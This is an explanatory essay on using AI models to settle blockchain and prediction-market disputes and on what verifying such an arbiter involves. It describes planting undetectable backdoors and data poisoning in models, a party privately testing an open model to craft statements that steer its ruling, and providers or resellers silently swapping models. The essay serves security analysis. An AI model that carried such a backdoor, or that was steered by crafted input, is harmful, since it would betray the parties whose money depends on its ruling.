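# Verifying AI models used as dispute arbiters in decentralised systems

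## How decentralised systems settle disputes, and the proposal to let an AI model decide

An AI arbiter is an AI model, or a group of models, whose output decides a dispute and releases money to one side. The idea comes from people who build on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls the record. Programs on a blockchain can hold and pay out large sums without a bank, but they have no court attached. When two parties disagree about who has earned a payment, the owners of a particular digital token often vote to settle it. Several of those votes have gone badly enough that some developers and economists would rather have a language model decide. Anyone with money at stake would then want to know that the agreed model produced the ruling, and that the other side had not worked out beforehand how to steer it.

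### Smart contracts and oracles

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them once certain conditions are met. All the computers that maintain the chain run the program on the same data and must reach the same result, so neither party depends on the other's willingness to pay. Because the results must match, the program can read a date, a balance or a message already on the chain, but it cannot consult a news site. Two computers that loaded the site at slightly different times could see different pages and end up with different records of who owns what.

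An oracle is a service that supplies a smart contract with facts about the outside world. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a design proposal from Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised computing for AI, gives the examples of whether a flight was late, whether it rained and where a stock index closed. For prices, the process is nearly mechanical. Polymarket, a large prediction market where people trade contracts on whether some event will happen, settles bets on short-term price moves by comparing two averages from one data feed. According to its documentation, the same observations always give the same answer. A feed can still be wrong, however. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris that settled in April 2026 on the readings of one airport sensor, although no other source of weather data for the city agreed with them. One trader made more than $21,000, and the authorities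 began to investigate whether somebody had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

No instrument reports whether a politician has conceded or a builder has finished a job. *Resolution Patterns*, a guide for developers on the Sui blockchain, makes this point about all outcomes other than prices, although some, such as temperature, can be measured with an instrument. It describes the usual solution, in which somebody proposes an answer and backs it with money and, if anybody objects, a higher authority decides.

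Suppose a client hires a contractor to write a stock-keeping program for $50,000. The client pays the money into a smart contract, which holds it in escrow, so neither side can touch it until the job is settled. The written agreement requires the program to import suppliers' price lists "reliably". The contractor delivers on time, but the client finds that some lists fail to load and refuses to release the money. The contractor answers that those files were already malformed. The smart contract can confirm that it holds the $50,000 and that a delivery arrived before the deadline, but its code cannot determine whether "reliably" covers malformed files. Somebody has to read the agreement, the program and a statement from each side, then instruct the smart contract to pay the contractor, refund the client or split the money. If an AI model does this, the model is the arbiter, its output is the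 ruling, and the exact set of documents and data it receives is the evidence bundle.

### How UMA settles a Polymarket dispute

Sui's developers call UMA's oracle, which Polymarket adopted in 2022, the reference design for such cases. It is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts an answer as true unless somebody pays to object. Once an outcome seems known, a proposer names the winning side and posts a bond, typically $750, which the proposer forfeits if the answer is wrong or premature. A two-hour challenge period follows. If nobody objects, the market closes, winning shares pay $1 each and losing shares pay nothing. The proposer gets the bond back, plus a small reward.

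An objector has to post a bond of the same size as the proposer's. The first objection only starts a new round with a new proposal. If somebody challenges that too, UMA's token holders vote on the question. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a contract that took this path in December 2026, on whether anyone had moved bitcoin from wallets attributed to the currency's anonymous creator. Traders twice proposed "Yes", others challenged both proposals, and the contract went into final review. A debate of 24 to 48 hours precedes a vote, and anyone can post evidence in UMA's chat channels during it. Voters then have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it, according to UMA. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, or locked up in the system. Polymarket explains that a proposer who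 wins gets the bond back plus half of the objector's. A disputed market takes four to six days from first proposal to payout.

Voters also have something to lose. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the documentation of the voting system, a voter who backs the losing answer or fails to vote forfeits 0.1% of the stake, and the voters on the winning side share the proceeds. "Wrong" here can only mean "in the minority", since the system holds no separate record of the truth. The design relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point: people who must give matching answers without conferring tend to pick the one that stands out, and the true answer usually stands out. (UMA's voters can confer, in the chat channels, up to the moment they vote and beyond it.)

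An answer passes only if at least 5 million tokens take part and 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the vote moves to another round, and after several failed rounds voters can delete the question without resolving it. The agreement threshold used to be 50%. UMA's *Increase SPAT to 65%* proposed raising it because a dispute could pass with nearly half of the participants against. Turnout in 2025 averaged 92% of staked tokens. At that turnout, 65% of the stake is about 71% of the votes cast.

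The process is less open than the word "decentralised" suggests. In August 2025 UMA's voters approved a contract that lets only approved users propose outcomes, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, although Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can. Polymarket chooses which markets the restriction applies to. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. The list had 177 addresses that November, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) attributes to it a 59% drop in incorrect proposals and a 68% drop in disputes. Those are UMA's own numbers from a comparison of single months, and the mix of markets may have shifted between them. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security firm's review of the code that links UMA to Polymarket's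 newer markets, also lists administrators who can upgrade the contracts, change bonds and settle requests, and assumes that all of them act honestly. An AI arbiter would therefore compete with a token vote that already relies partly on trusted people.

### Human juries

Kleros, an arbitration service on the Ethereum blockchain, seats a small jury for each case instead of polling every token holder. People who want to serve lock up Kleros's token, and a program draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who have locked up more. The jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who side with the majority earn a fee, the others lose part of their deposit, and a party who dislikes the result can pay to put the case before a larger jury. The client and the contractor could have named Kleros in their smart contract. Kleros's jurors, like UMA's voters, would be looking for a focal point, but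 Oxford Law Blogs (2026) carried an objection that many of the disputes that reach a tribunal, perhaps most, have none, because parties who could both see the right answer would have settled and saved the cost. The objection seems correct as applied to the word "reliably". Only 11 UMA votes in 2025 ended with a majority below 65%, but this is weaker evidence against the objection than it appears, because the penalty encourages voters to agree, and they can do so by guessing how the others will vote, whether or not the evidence supports that answer.

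### Why people looked for a replacement

Critics of token voting often cite two Polymarket disputes from 2025. One was over a contract that asked whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April. The contract had $7 million in bets on it and settled as "Yes", although there was no evidence that a deal existed. Gensyn says a single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens "forced" the result. However, a quarter of the tokens was not enough to win a vote that needed half, so other voters must also have voted "Yes". Some may have believed that answer, while others may have expected the large holder's side to win and joined it to avoid the penalty. If some did vote for that second reason, a holder with a large minority of the tokens can sway a vote just by making its preference known.

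The other contract was on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. Its trading volume exceeded $200 million. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which the BBC and other outlets called a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders replied that a suit needs a tie or matching pieces. Traders proposed both "Yes" and "No", others challenged both, and the token holders settled on "No". Losing traders said the vote had been captured. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated it.

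Evidence about who votes came in May 2026, when Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, examined the system for the *Wall Street Journal*. Most voters are anonymous, they reported, and no rule stops a token holder from voting on a bet in which that holder has money. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, relays the newspaper's figures from blockchain data:

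- At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.
- In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

A link to a trading account does not prove that a vote was dishonest, but the one-in-five figure is probably too low, because voters can easily trade from a wallet that nobody has linked to the one they vote with. One prominent voter, who was removed from a UMA voting group over allegations of manipulation, admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them. The voter told the *Journal* that the only choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest".

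A separate Bloomberg analysis, summarised by Briefs (2026), found that nine anonymous wallets had outsized control over disputed bets. It also counted 230 contested contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading volume. Gensyn puts the nine wallets' share of the voting power at nearly half. If that is also their share of staked tokens, they fall short of the 65% needed to impose an answer but can block one by voting together.

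The penalty does little to deter such a voter. Someone with $1 million of staked tokens loses $1,000 for ending up in the minority. If the same person would gain $50,000 from the false answer winning, voting for it is profitable if the vote raises its chance of winning by more than about two percentage points. This rough calculation ignores any fall in the token's price after a discredited vote, which would hurt the largest holders most. How much that risk deters someone who can sell is unclear.

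Disputes have become more common. Polymarket had more than 1,150 in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes how a market on peace with Iran stalled in June over whether an interim agreement was "permanent". A lawsuit followed in July, alleging that the whole process is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026). Corrupt voters are not the only problem, because honest voters or an AI model would still have had to decide what counts as a suit.

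### Hall's proposal

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, argued for letting a language model settle disputed markets in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, which a16z crypto published in January 2026. Hall starts from a market on Venezuela's presidential election, which drew more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and under the contract's wording the market could be settled by either the official result or the consensus of credible reporting. Under Hall's scheme, whoever creates a contract specifies, along with the question, the dated version of the language model that will judge the outcome, the exact text of the prompt (the model's instructions), and the information sources the model may consult. The creator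 fixes this specification on the blockchain before trading opens, so traders can inspect it and stay away if they dislike it. To settle the contract, the model runs with that prompt and consults those sources, and the contract pays out according to its judgment.

Hall wants any method of settling contracts to have four properties. It should resist manipulation, so that traders cannot profit by bribing voters or editing a source. It should be reasonably accurate, meaning right in most cases and free of systematic error. It should have "ex ante transparency", meaning traders know before they bet exactly how the decision will be made. And it should have credible neutrality, meaning traders have grounds to believe that it favours nobody. Token voting does worst on neutrality, because large holders decide contracts that they have bet on. A language model owns no tokens and cannot take a bribe,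 and Hall argues that any biases it has come from the model itself, not from interested people deciding case by case. But the people who run the model may still have an interest in the outcome, since a provider's employees can place bets like anyone else.

The a16z crypto essay acknowledges several limits. Models misread articles, invent facts and apply criteria inconsistently. An attacker might plant a story in a source that the prompt names, which would be expensive with a major newspaper but feasible with a small site, so Hall recommends using several overlapping sources. An attacker might also try to corrupt the model's training data, though this would have to happen long before the contract existed and might not work. If each market uses its own model and prompt, traders will struggle to compare contracts and trading will fragment. People would still have to decide which models to trust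 and what to do about an obviously wrong answer. Hall suggests starting with low-stakes contracts to build a track record. Other designs, such as that of the blockchain project GenLayer, replace the single model with a panel.

Hall responds to the problem of errors by arguing that a model needs to be predictable more than perfect. If traders know that a model leans towards official announcements, for example, the market price will reflect that. This works tolerably well in a market with many traders and public evidence, such as newspaper reports, that neither side controls. It works badly for the $50,000 escrow, because the client and the contractor write much of the evidence themselves, with the ruling in mind. If the model's reactions are easy to predict, a careful contractor can tailor the evidence to them.

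### What a commitment fixes

The scheme depends on fixing the model in advance, a requirement Hall doesn't examine closely enough. A language model turns input into output using its weights, which are numbers learned in training. A large model has billions of them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else can only send text to the provider's interface and get text back.

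People can use a blockchain to prove that a file has not changed without storing the whole file there. They publish a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from the file by a public formula called a hash function. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and the formula is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. A commitment need not reveal anything about the file, so the contractor could commit to a statement on Monday, disclose it on Friday, and prove that it had not changed.

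A commitment fixes only the file that went into the formula. a16z crypto's proposal commits to a version name, and Hall then writes that the weights are fixed from that time on, but they stay fixed only if the provider leaves them unchanged. A fingerprint of the version name proves only that the name has not changed. The provider could keep the name but adjust the weights, switch to a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or place hidden instructions ahead of the agreed prompt, and the commitment on the blockchain would still match. The provider could also retire the model before the contract falls due, leaving no model to run.

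With an open-weight model, the smart contract can hold a fingerprint of the weights, and either party can download the file and check it against the fingerprint. Gensyn's proposal includes committing to the weights and fixing the prompt before a market opens. This is a much stronger promise, but it only identifies the file and doesn't show that it produced the ruling. To show that, someone has to run the model again or supply some other proof.

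In the escrow, the client and the contractor could commit on the first day to the model, the prompt and their written agreement. They could not commit to the rest of the evidence bundle, because the program and the two statements would not exist yet. Each side would write its statement later, knowing which model would read it. If the weights are public, the contractor could run the model privately and try different statements until it rules in the contractor's favour. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised this objection in January 2024, two years before Hall's proposal.

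## The argument that an AI arbiter is either uncheckable or open to attack

Buterin raised the objection in an essay on how blockchains and AI might combine, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. One of the uses it considers is an AI judge that decides whether a piece of contracted work is acceptable, which is exactly the question in the $50,000 escrow. The argument itself is only a couple of sentences long. Set out as premises, it runs:

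1. If the arbiter is a closed model, nobody outside the provider can verify its inner workings.
2. An arbiter that nobody can verify is no better than a centralised service, meaning one run by a single company that everyone has to trust.
3. If the arbiter is an open model, an attacker can download it and simulate it on a private machine.
4. An attack that fools the copy will also fool the live system, so the attacker can perfect it in private before submitting anything.

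If an AI arbiter uses a closed model, its users must trust it as much as they would a company's complaints department, and if it uses an open model, it is exposed to attacks they won't anticipate. Buterin concluded that people should be very careful about building AI arbiters, not that nobody should build them.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the model decides alone and its ruling is final. If the client could appeal to a person, a contractor who fooled the model would win the first ruling and some bargaining power, but might still lose the $50,000.

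It also assumes that the attacker writes part of what the model reads. This is plainly true of the escrow but less true of an election market that a model settles using reports from several large newspapers.

Even in the escrow, an attack found on the copy works on the live model only if that model receives similar input. The contractor knows the agreement, the prompt and the program, but perhaps not what the client will say. If both sides had to publish a commitment to their statements before either could read the other's, the contractor would need a statement that wins against whatever the client has written. This would make an attack harder to find, though the contractor could still guess the client's likely complaints and test against many versions of them.

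Finally, the choice between closed and open models omits a third option, in which the operator keeps the weights secret but proves that they produced the ruling. Buterin discusses this option in the same essay and doubts it, partly because the cryptography requires a lot of computation and partly because attackers can find a model's weaknesses without seeing its weights.

### Four things that "verify" can mean

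Suppose the contractor loses and suspects foul play. The contractor might want to check four things: which weights the arbiter ran on (identity), whether the ruling came from those weights given the agreed prompt and evidence bundle (execution), how the developer trained the weights (provenance), and whether the ruling was right and hard to manipulate (soundness). An arbiter can pass some of these checks and fail others; for example, a model with the right fingerprint, run exactly as agreed, can still misread the word "reliably".

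| Meaning | Question about the escrow | Does publishing the weights settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which weights did the arbiter run on? | Mostly. Anyone can match the published file to the fingerprint in the smart contract, but whether the operator loaded that file is a matter of execution. |
| Execution | Did the ruling come from those weights, the agreed prompt and the evidence bundle? | No, but other people can now run the model and compare. |
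| Provenance | What data and procedure did the developer use in training? | No. |
| Soundness | Is the ruling right, and could one side have steered it? | No. Honest testers can look for weaknesses, and so can attackers. |

With a closed model, the parties have to trust the provider on all four, except for what they can infer from the model's answers. Publishing the weights doesn't fully solve this. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall's proposal, points out that the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. Graphics processors carry out thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which they finish varies slightly. The resulting small differences can build up into a different output. The losing side could therefore run the agreed model again and get the opposite ruling, and the parties would have no way to tell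 which ruling should count.

Buterin objects to open models because they are easy to attack, but he seems to accept that people can at least verify them. This overstates how well people can verify an open model, especially its provenance.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Provenance matters because whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen output when the input contains a certain trigger. An arbiter with a backdoor would rule normally in almost every dispute, but would rule for any party that put the trigger in its statement.

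*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans, and Snoogle hides a backdoor in it. The classifier still does well when the bank tests it on held-back applications, because ordinary applications almost never contain the backdoor's trigger. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which few digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan. The developer of an AI arbiter could likewise sell parties to a dispute advice on how to change their statements so that the arbiter rules for them.

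Formally, the backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* that the classifier labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one trained by an honest developer. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, as is standard in cryptography.

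One of their constructions works on any model. It relies on digital signatures, short strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The developer adds a signature checker to the model, which changes the output when part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs cannot make a new one. This considerably strengthens Buterin's first premise, because querying the model through a provider's interface would not expose such a backdoor. However, anyone who could inspect the weights might notice the checker.

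The other construction is hard to detect even when an examiner can inspect the model. Training normally starts from random numbers. The dishonest developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with those numbers, picking ones that look random but conceal a pattern. An examiner who sees the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still has no efficient way to find the pattern, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model: neural networks with a single hidden layer, and random Fourier features, a method that passes data through a layer of random waves and trains only the step after it.

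*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original proof of undetectable backdoors needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines what "clean" weights look like. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a trained language model. Later researchers extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can work out how. That method remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the work to deep networks and gives a stronger guarantee that even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner find the backdoor. These proofs don't yet give a dishonest developer a practical way to tamper with a model large enough to judge disputes, but they do show that a clean test result can't prove a model has no backdoor.

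Undetectable backdoors also affect soundness. A training method might always produce classifiers that nobody can trick with small changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if such a method allows an undetectable backdoor, there is also a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, but that the holder of the key can trick on every input. A certificate of robustness based only on examining the finished weights would therefore provide little assurance if the developer were dishonest.

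### What a defender can recover

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a contrary result for data poisoning, a common type of attack in which the attacker slips examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the desired output. Because the model has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, a defender who has the weights and as many correctly labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will also fail to install it.

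Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the key was designed to be hard to learn.

It is doubtful how much this would protect an arbiter, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. In the escrow, these would be earlier disputes that somebody had recognised as corrupt, and the money from those would be gone. An attacker who used the trigger only in a few large cases might never supply enough examples. The proof also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels on the training examples, not those a developer creates by tampering with the random numbers or writing the backdoor directly into the weights. The result therefore gives some reassurance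 about outsiders who plant text on websites, but much less about the company that trains the model.

### Why publishing everything still leaves the developer to trust

To help establish a model's provenance, a developer can make it fully transparent by publishing the training data and the training pipeline (the code and settings) as well as the weights. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed what this achieves and concluded that users must still trust the developer to a significant degree.

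They compare such models with open-source software, which anyone can rebuild from its published code and check bit by bit against the distributed version. Checking a language model this way would require training it again, which very few organisations can afford. Even then the comparison would fail, because training the same model twice on the same data does not give the same weights. Users therefore can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

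The training data is too large for anyone to inspect closely. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and an attacker can disguise them, for instance by encrypting the harmful part. If somebody finds one, the developer can plausibly say it came from a website they had copied. Developers also train on text that other language models wrote, and a model can pick up traits from the model that produced its training text. Some programs that look for signs of poisoning work well, but such programs often miss poisoning that doesn't rely on a trigger.

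Most open-weight models are far from fully transparent. Zingg and colleagues list Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 among those whose developers publish the weights but keep the training data and pipeline closed. Two parties who chose one of these models for their escrow could confirm that they had the right file but would know little about how the model was trained.

Several techniques try to prove how training went, with limited success so far:

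- Proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps records of the training for others to check, is too fragile to rely on.
- Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its hidden inputs, cost too much when the computation is the training of a whole model.
- Verifiable training has worked for models with about a billion weights, but it isn't yet efficient enough for the largest models and demands a lot of computing from whoever does the checking.
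- Attested training runs the process inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement of what it ran. Users then have to trust the maker of the chip instead of the developer, and researchers have shown it only for small models and for adjustments to existing ones.

Any such proof would have to include the random numbers, because a developer can hide things in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the person checking could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. This works if the developer only rents out computing power for a fixed recipe. It is much harder if the customer also relies on the developer's expertise to design the recipe, as users of language models do.

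The parties might try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Further training does not remove the signature-based kind. Adding random noise to the input before the classifier reads it breaks the trigger if the noise is somewhat larger than the attacker's change, so whoever adds the noise needs to know roughly how large that change can be. For the bank it may be a few digits, but a party to a dispute writes an entire statement and can change as much of it as it likes.

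In the a16z crypto essay, Hall plays down the risk of poisoned training data because the attacker would have to start so early. This is reasonable for an outsider targeting one contract, but less convincing for a developer, who is already at work long before the contract exists. It also fits poorly with Hall's recommendation that the community settle on standard combinations of model and prompt. If thousands of contracts used the same default, a single trigger would work on all of them, and the reward for planting it would grow with every new contract. The dishonest party could also be someone other than the company itself. In *On Trust*, a talk on these results, Goldwasser (2024) counts individual employees of the company and whoever supplies the random numbers as possible adversaries.

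### Whether an uncheckable arbiter is no better than a company

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because an arbiter that no one can verify can still be better than the alternative. For many prediction markets, the alternative is a vote by token holders who may have bet on the result.

Devor (2026), in *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had a live bet on the question, and every such vote matched the voter's bet. The *Wall Street Journal* found a stake in about one dispute in five. The gap is too wide to be sampling error, so the two newspapers probably counted different things or covered different periods. The match between bets and votes is weaker evidence of self-interested voting than it seems,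 because people bet on what they believe and would honestly vote for it too. UMA's co-founder told Devor that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result.

A closed model looks better than these voters on conflicts of interest. Its provider has probably never heard of the client or the contractor. An employee who wanted to favour one of them would have to work out which of the company's millions of requests decided the escrow and then change the answer, whereas a token holder with a conflict only has to vote. This advantage shrinks as the sums grow, because an employee has far more reason to look for a request that decides a $200 million market. It also depends on the provider not changing the model after the parties have named it, which the parties can't enforce.

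Some people favour a centralised service. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, decides disputed contracts itself, and Chepkova notes that it does so as an exchange registered with the US derivatives regulator. Nic Carter, a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, told the *Journal* that Polymarket should also decide disputes itself instead of leaving them to anonymous token holders. Polymarket already steps in sometimes. In a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping in March 2026, the company announced that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. According to Devor, dozens of voters then switched sides, and the market settled as "No".

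A trader who loses on Kalshi knows which company made the decision and which regulator oversees it. The provider of a closed model may not know that its model is judging disputes, and it has promised the parties nothing. A closed arbiter is probably more neutral than a conflicted voter but less accountable than a regulated exchange. Buterin's second premise is therefore true if "no better" means "no easier to verify", but false as a general ranking. Buterin also notes that society already relies on many algorithms that nobody can hold to account. But people often put money into a smart contract to avoid depending on a company in this way, and for them the premise is still mostly persuasive.

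### AI as a player and AI as the rules

Buterin's essay sorts the uses of AI into four categories: a player in a mechanism, an interface through which people use it, part of its rules, or its objective. For arbiters, the important difference is between players and rules. A player might be a program that trades in a prediction market. The rewards and penalties ultimately come from human judgments, and an AI that trades badly loses its owner's money. When an AI is part of the rules, a smart contract carries out whatever the model outputs. Buterin considers the player role the most workable use of AI on blockchains and urges great care when using AI as part of the rules.

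Hall's proposal makes the model part of the rules, so verification matters far more than if the model were only a player, such as a trader's software. If a trader's software uses bad weights, the trader bears the loss, so nobody else needs to know which weights it uses, who trained them or whether they contain a backdoor. When the model's output is the rule, the parties to the dispute bear the loss, so all four meanings of "verify" matter to them.

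The same model could do either job. In the escrow, an AI might propose how to divide the $50,000, with its owner posting a bond. The proposal would stand unless the client or the contractor paid to bring in a Kleros jury. If the contractor had used a private copy of the model to find a winning statement, the client could still object to the result. The owner of the fooled model would lose the bond. Buterin's fourth premise could therefore be true without the contractor getting the money.

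The drawback is that human jurors or token holders again make the final decision, and their failings were the reason for turning to AI. How much this matters depends on how often people object. Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months, so an AI that merely proposed outcomes could handle nearly all of them without a human vote. But the 0.21% includes the dispute over Zelensky's suit, the kind of case Hall wanted an AI to judge.

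## What can be checked about a closed model from outside

Buterin's first premise was that nobody outside the provider can verify a closed model's inner workings. Outsiders can still examine its answers, and researchers have developed tests that often catch a provider who regularly swaps one model for another, some of which cost less than a dollar to run. These tests are much less useful to the client and the contractor, who want to know which model ruled on their $50,000 dispute.

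### What can change behind a version name

The dated version name in Hall's scheme doesn't stop a provider from changing the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save money, or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before the user's text). Abraham and Bucknall (2026) add in *Silent Updates* that a provider can adjust the filters that screen inputs and outputs, or route some requests to another model. In the escrow, a new system prompt could matter as much as new weights, because one added sentence telling the model to be sceptical of unsupported complaints would help the contractor.

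Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but they also use aliases, which point to whichever version is current. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a smart contract that used that name would not have been tied to one version. Naming a specific version is better, but none of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that it is the one answering. The response includes a model name, but the provider fills it in.

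A closed model's behaviour can change without the company intending it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. That same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, at worst affecting 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). If an arbiter had used Claude to make a ruling during those weeks, even Anthropic might not have known that something was wrong with the ruling.

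The provider may also retire the model before the dispute arises. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. A contract due in June would have had no arbiter if it named Anthropic's service instead of Amazon's. The parties could name a successor in advance, but they might not be able to try it before agreeing to it.

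### Two versions of one model can rule differently

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros juries. Kleros's founder and two colleagues gave 99 of these disputes to language models, with the same decision rules that the human jurors had used, and reported the results in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human result.

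Given the same 99 disputes, the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, made the same decision as its predecessor in 88. Ten of the other 11 decisions changed from favouring the customer to favouring the exchange, and one changed the other way, so the exchange's share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in 85 tries. Chance is therefore not a good explanation for the shift, although the sample is small and comes from a single company.

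The models' written reasons suggest that the newer version was stricter about the burden of proof. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim. Neither approach is obviously wrong. In the escrow, a model like the newer one might rule against whichever side it treated as the claimant, either the contractor asking for payment or the client alleging a defect.

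Choosing the model can therefore mean choosing the winner. A company with thousands of similar disputes can run its old cases through every available model and write the most favourable one into its standard terms. A customer with a single $60 complaint has no old cases to test and no reason to spend money on testing. The Wolters Kluwer post suggests lists of approved models, a duty to disclose the version used, and a right to object to a model with a known leaning. These measures would help only if the version named in the contract is the one that decides the case.

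### How a substitution test works

One answer says little about which model produced it, because language models choose their words partly at random and different models often agree. Testers therefore compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method that later studies often use as a benchmark:

1. Choose some prompts. For their main experiments they took 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
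2. Send each prompt to the service about ten times, and collect as many answers from a reference, meaning a copy that is certainly the right model.
3. Measure how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Let *A* be the average count for two answers from the service, *B* the average for two from the reference, and *C* the average for one of each. The distance between the service and the reference is *A* + *B* − 2*C*. If both run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.
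4. Find out how large the distance can get by luck. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles, recompute the distance, and repeat many times.
5. Flag the service if its distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This sets the error rate at 5%, so the test will wrongly flag about one honest service in 20.

With about 250 answers from each side, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting changes such as lower precision or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it, with a stricter error rate of 1%, to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5, an entirely different model, did. A mismatch does not prove fraud, since lower precision or a badly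 implemented setting can also cause one.

Llama is open-weight, so the researchers could run the reference copy themselves. With a closed model, only the provider has a copy that is certain to be genuine. This is the main obstacle to testing a closed arbiter, and a better statistical test doesn't remove it.

### Testing without the weights

If the arbiter's operator buys access through a reseller, a tester can compare the reseller's answers with those from the provider's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three resellers that serve customers in countries where the official services are unavailable. They used a fingerprint test, which tries to recognise a model by its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 models on offer failed. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight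 model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

The researchers also tried the methods on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. The fingerprint test missed 5% of substitutions and Gao's test missed almost 19%. Both are accurate enough to be useful against a dishonest middleman, but they can't detect a provider swapping the model on its official service, because the swap also changes the reference they compare against.

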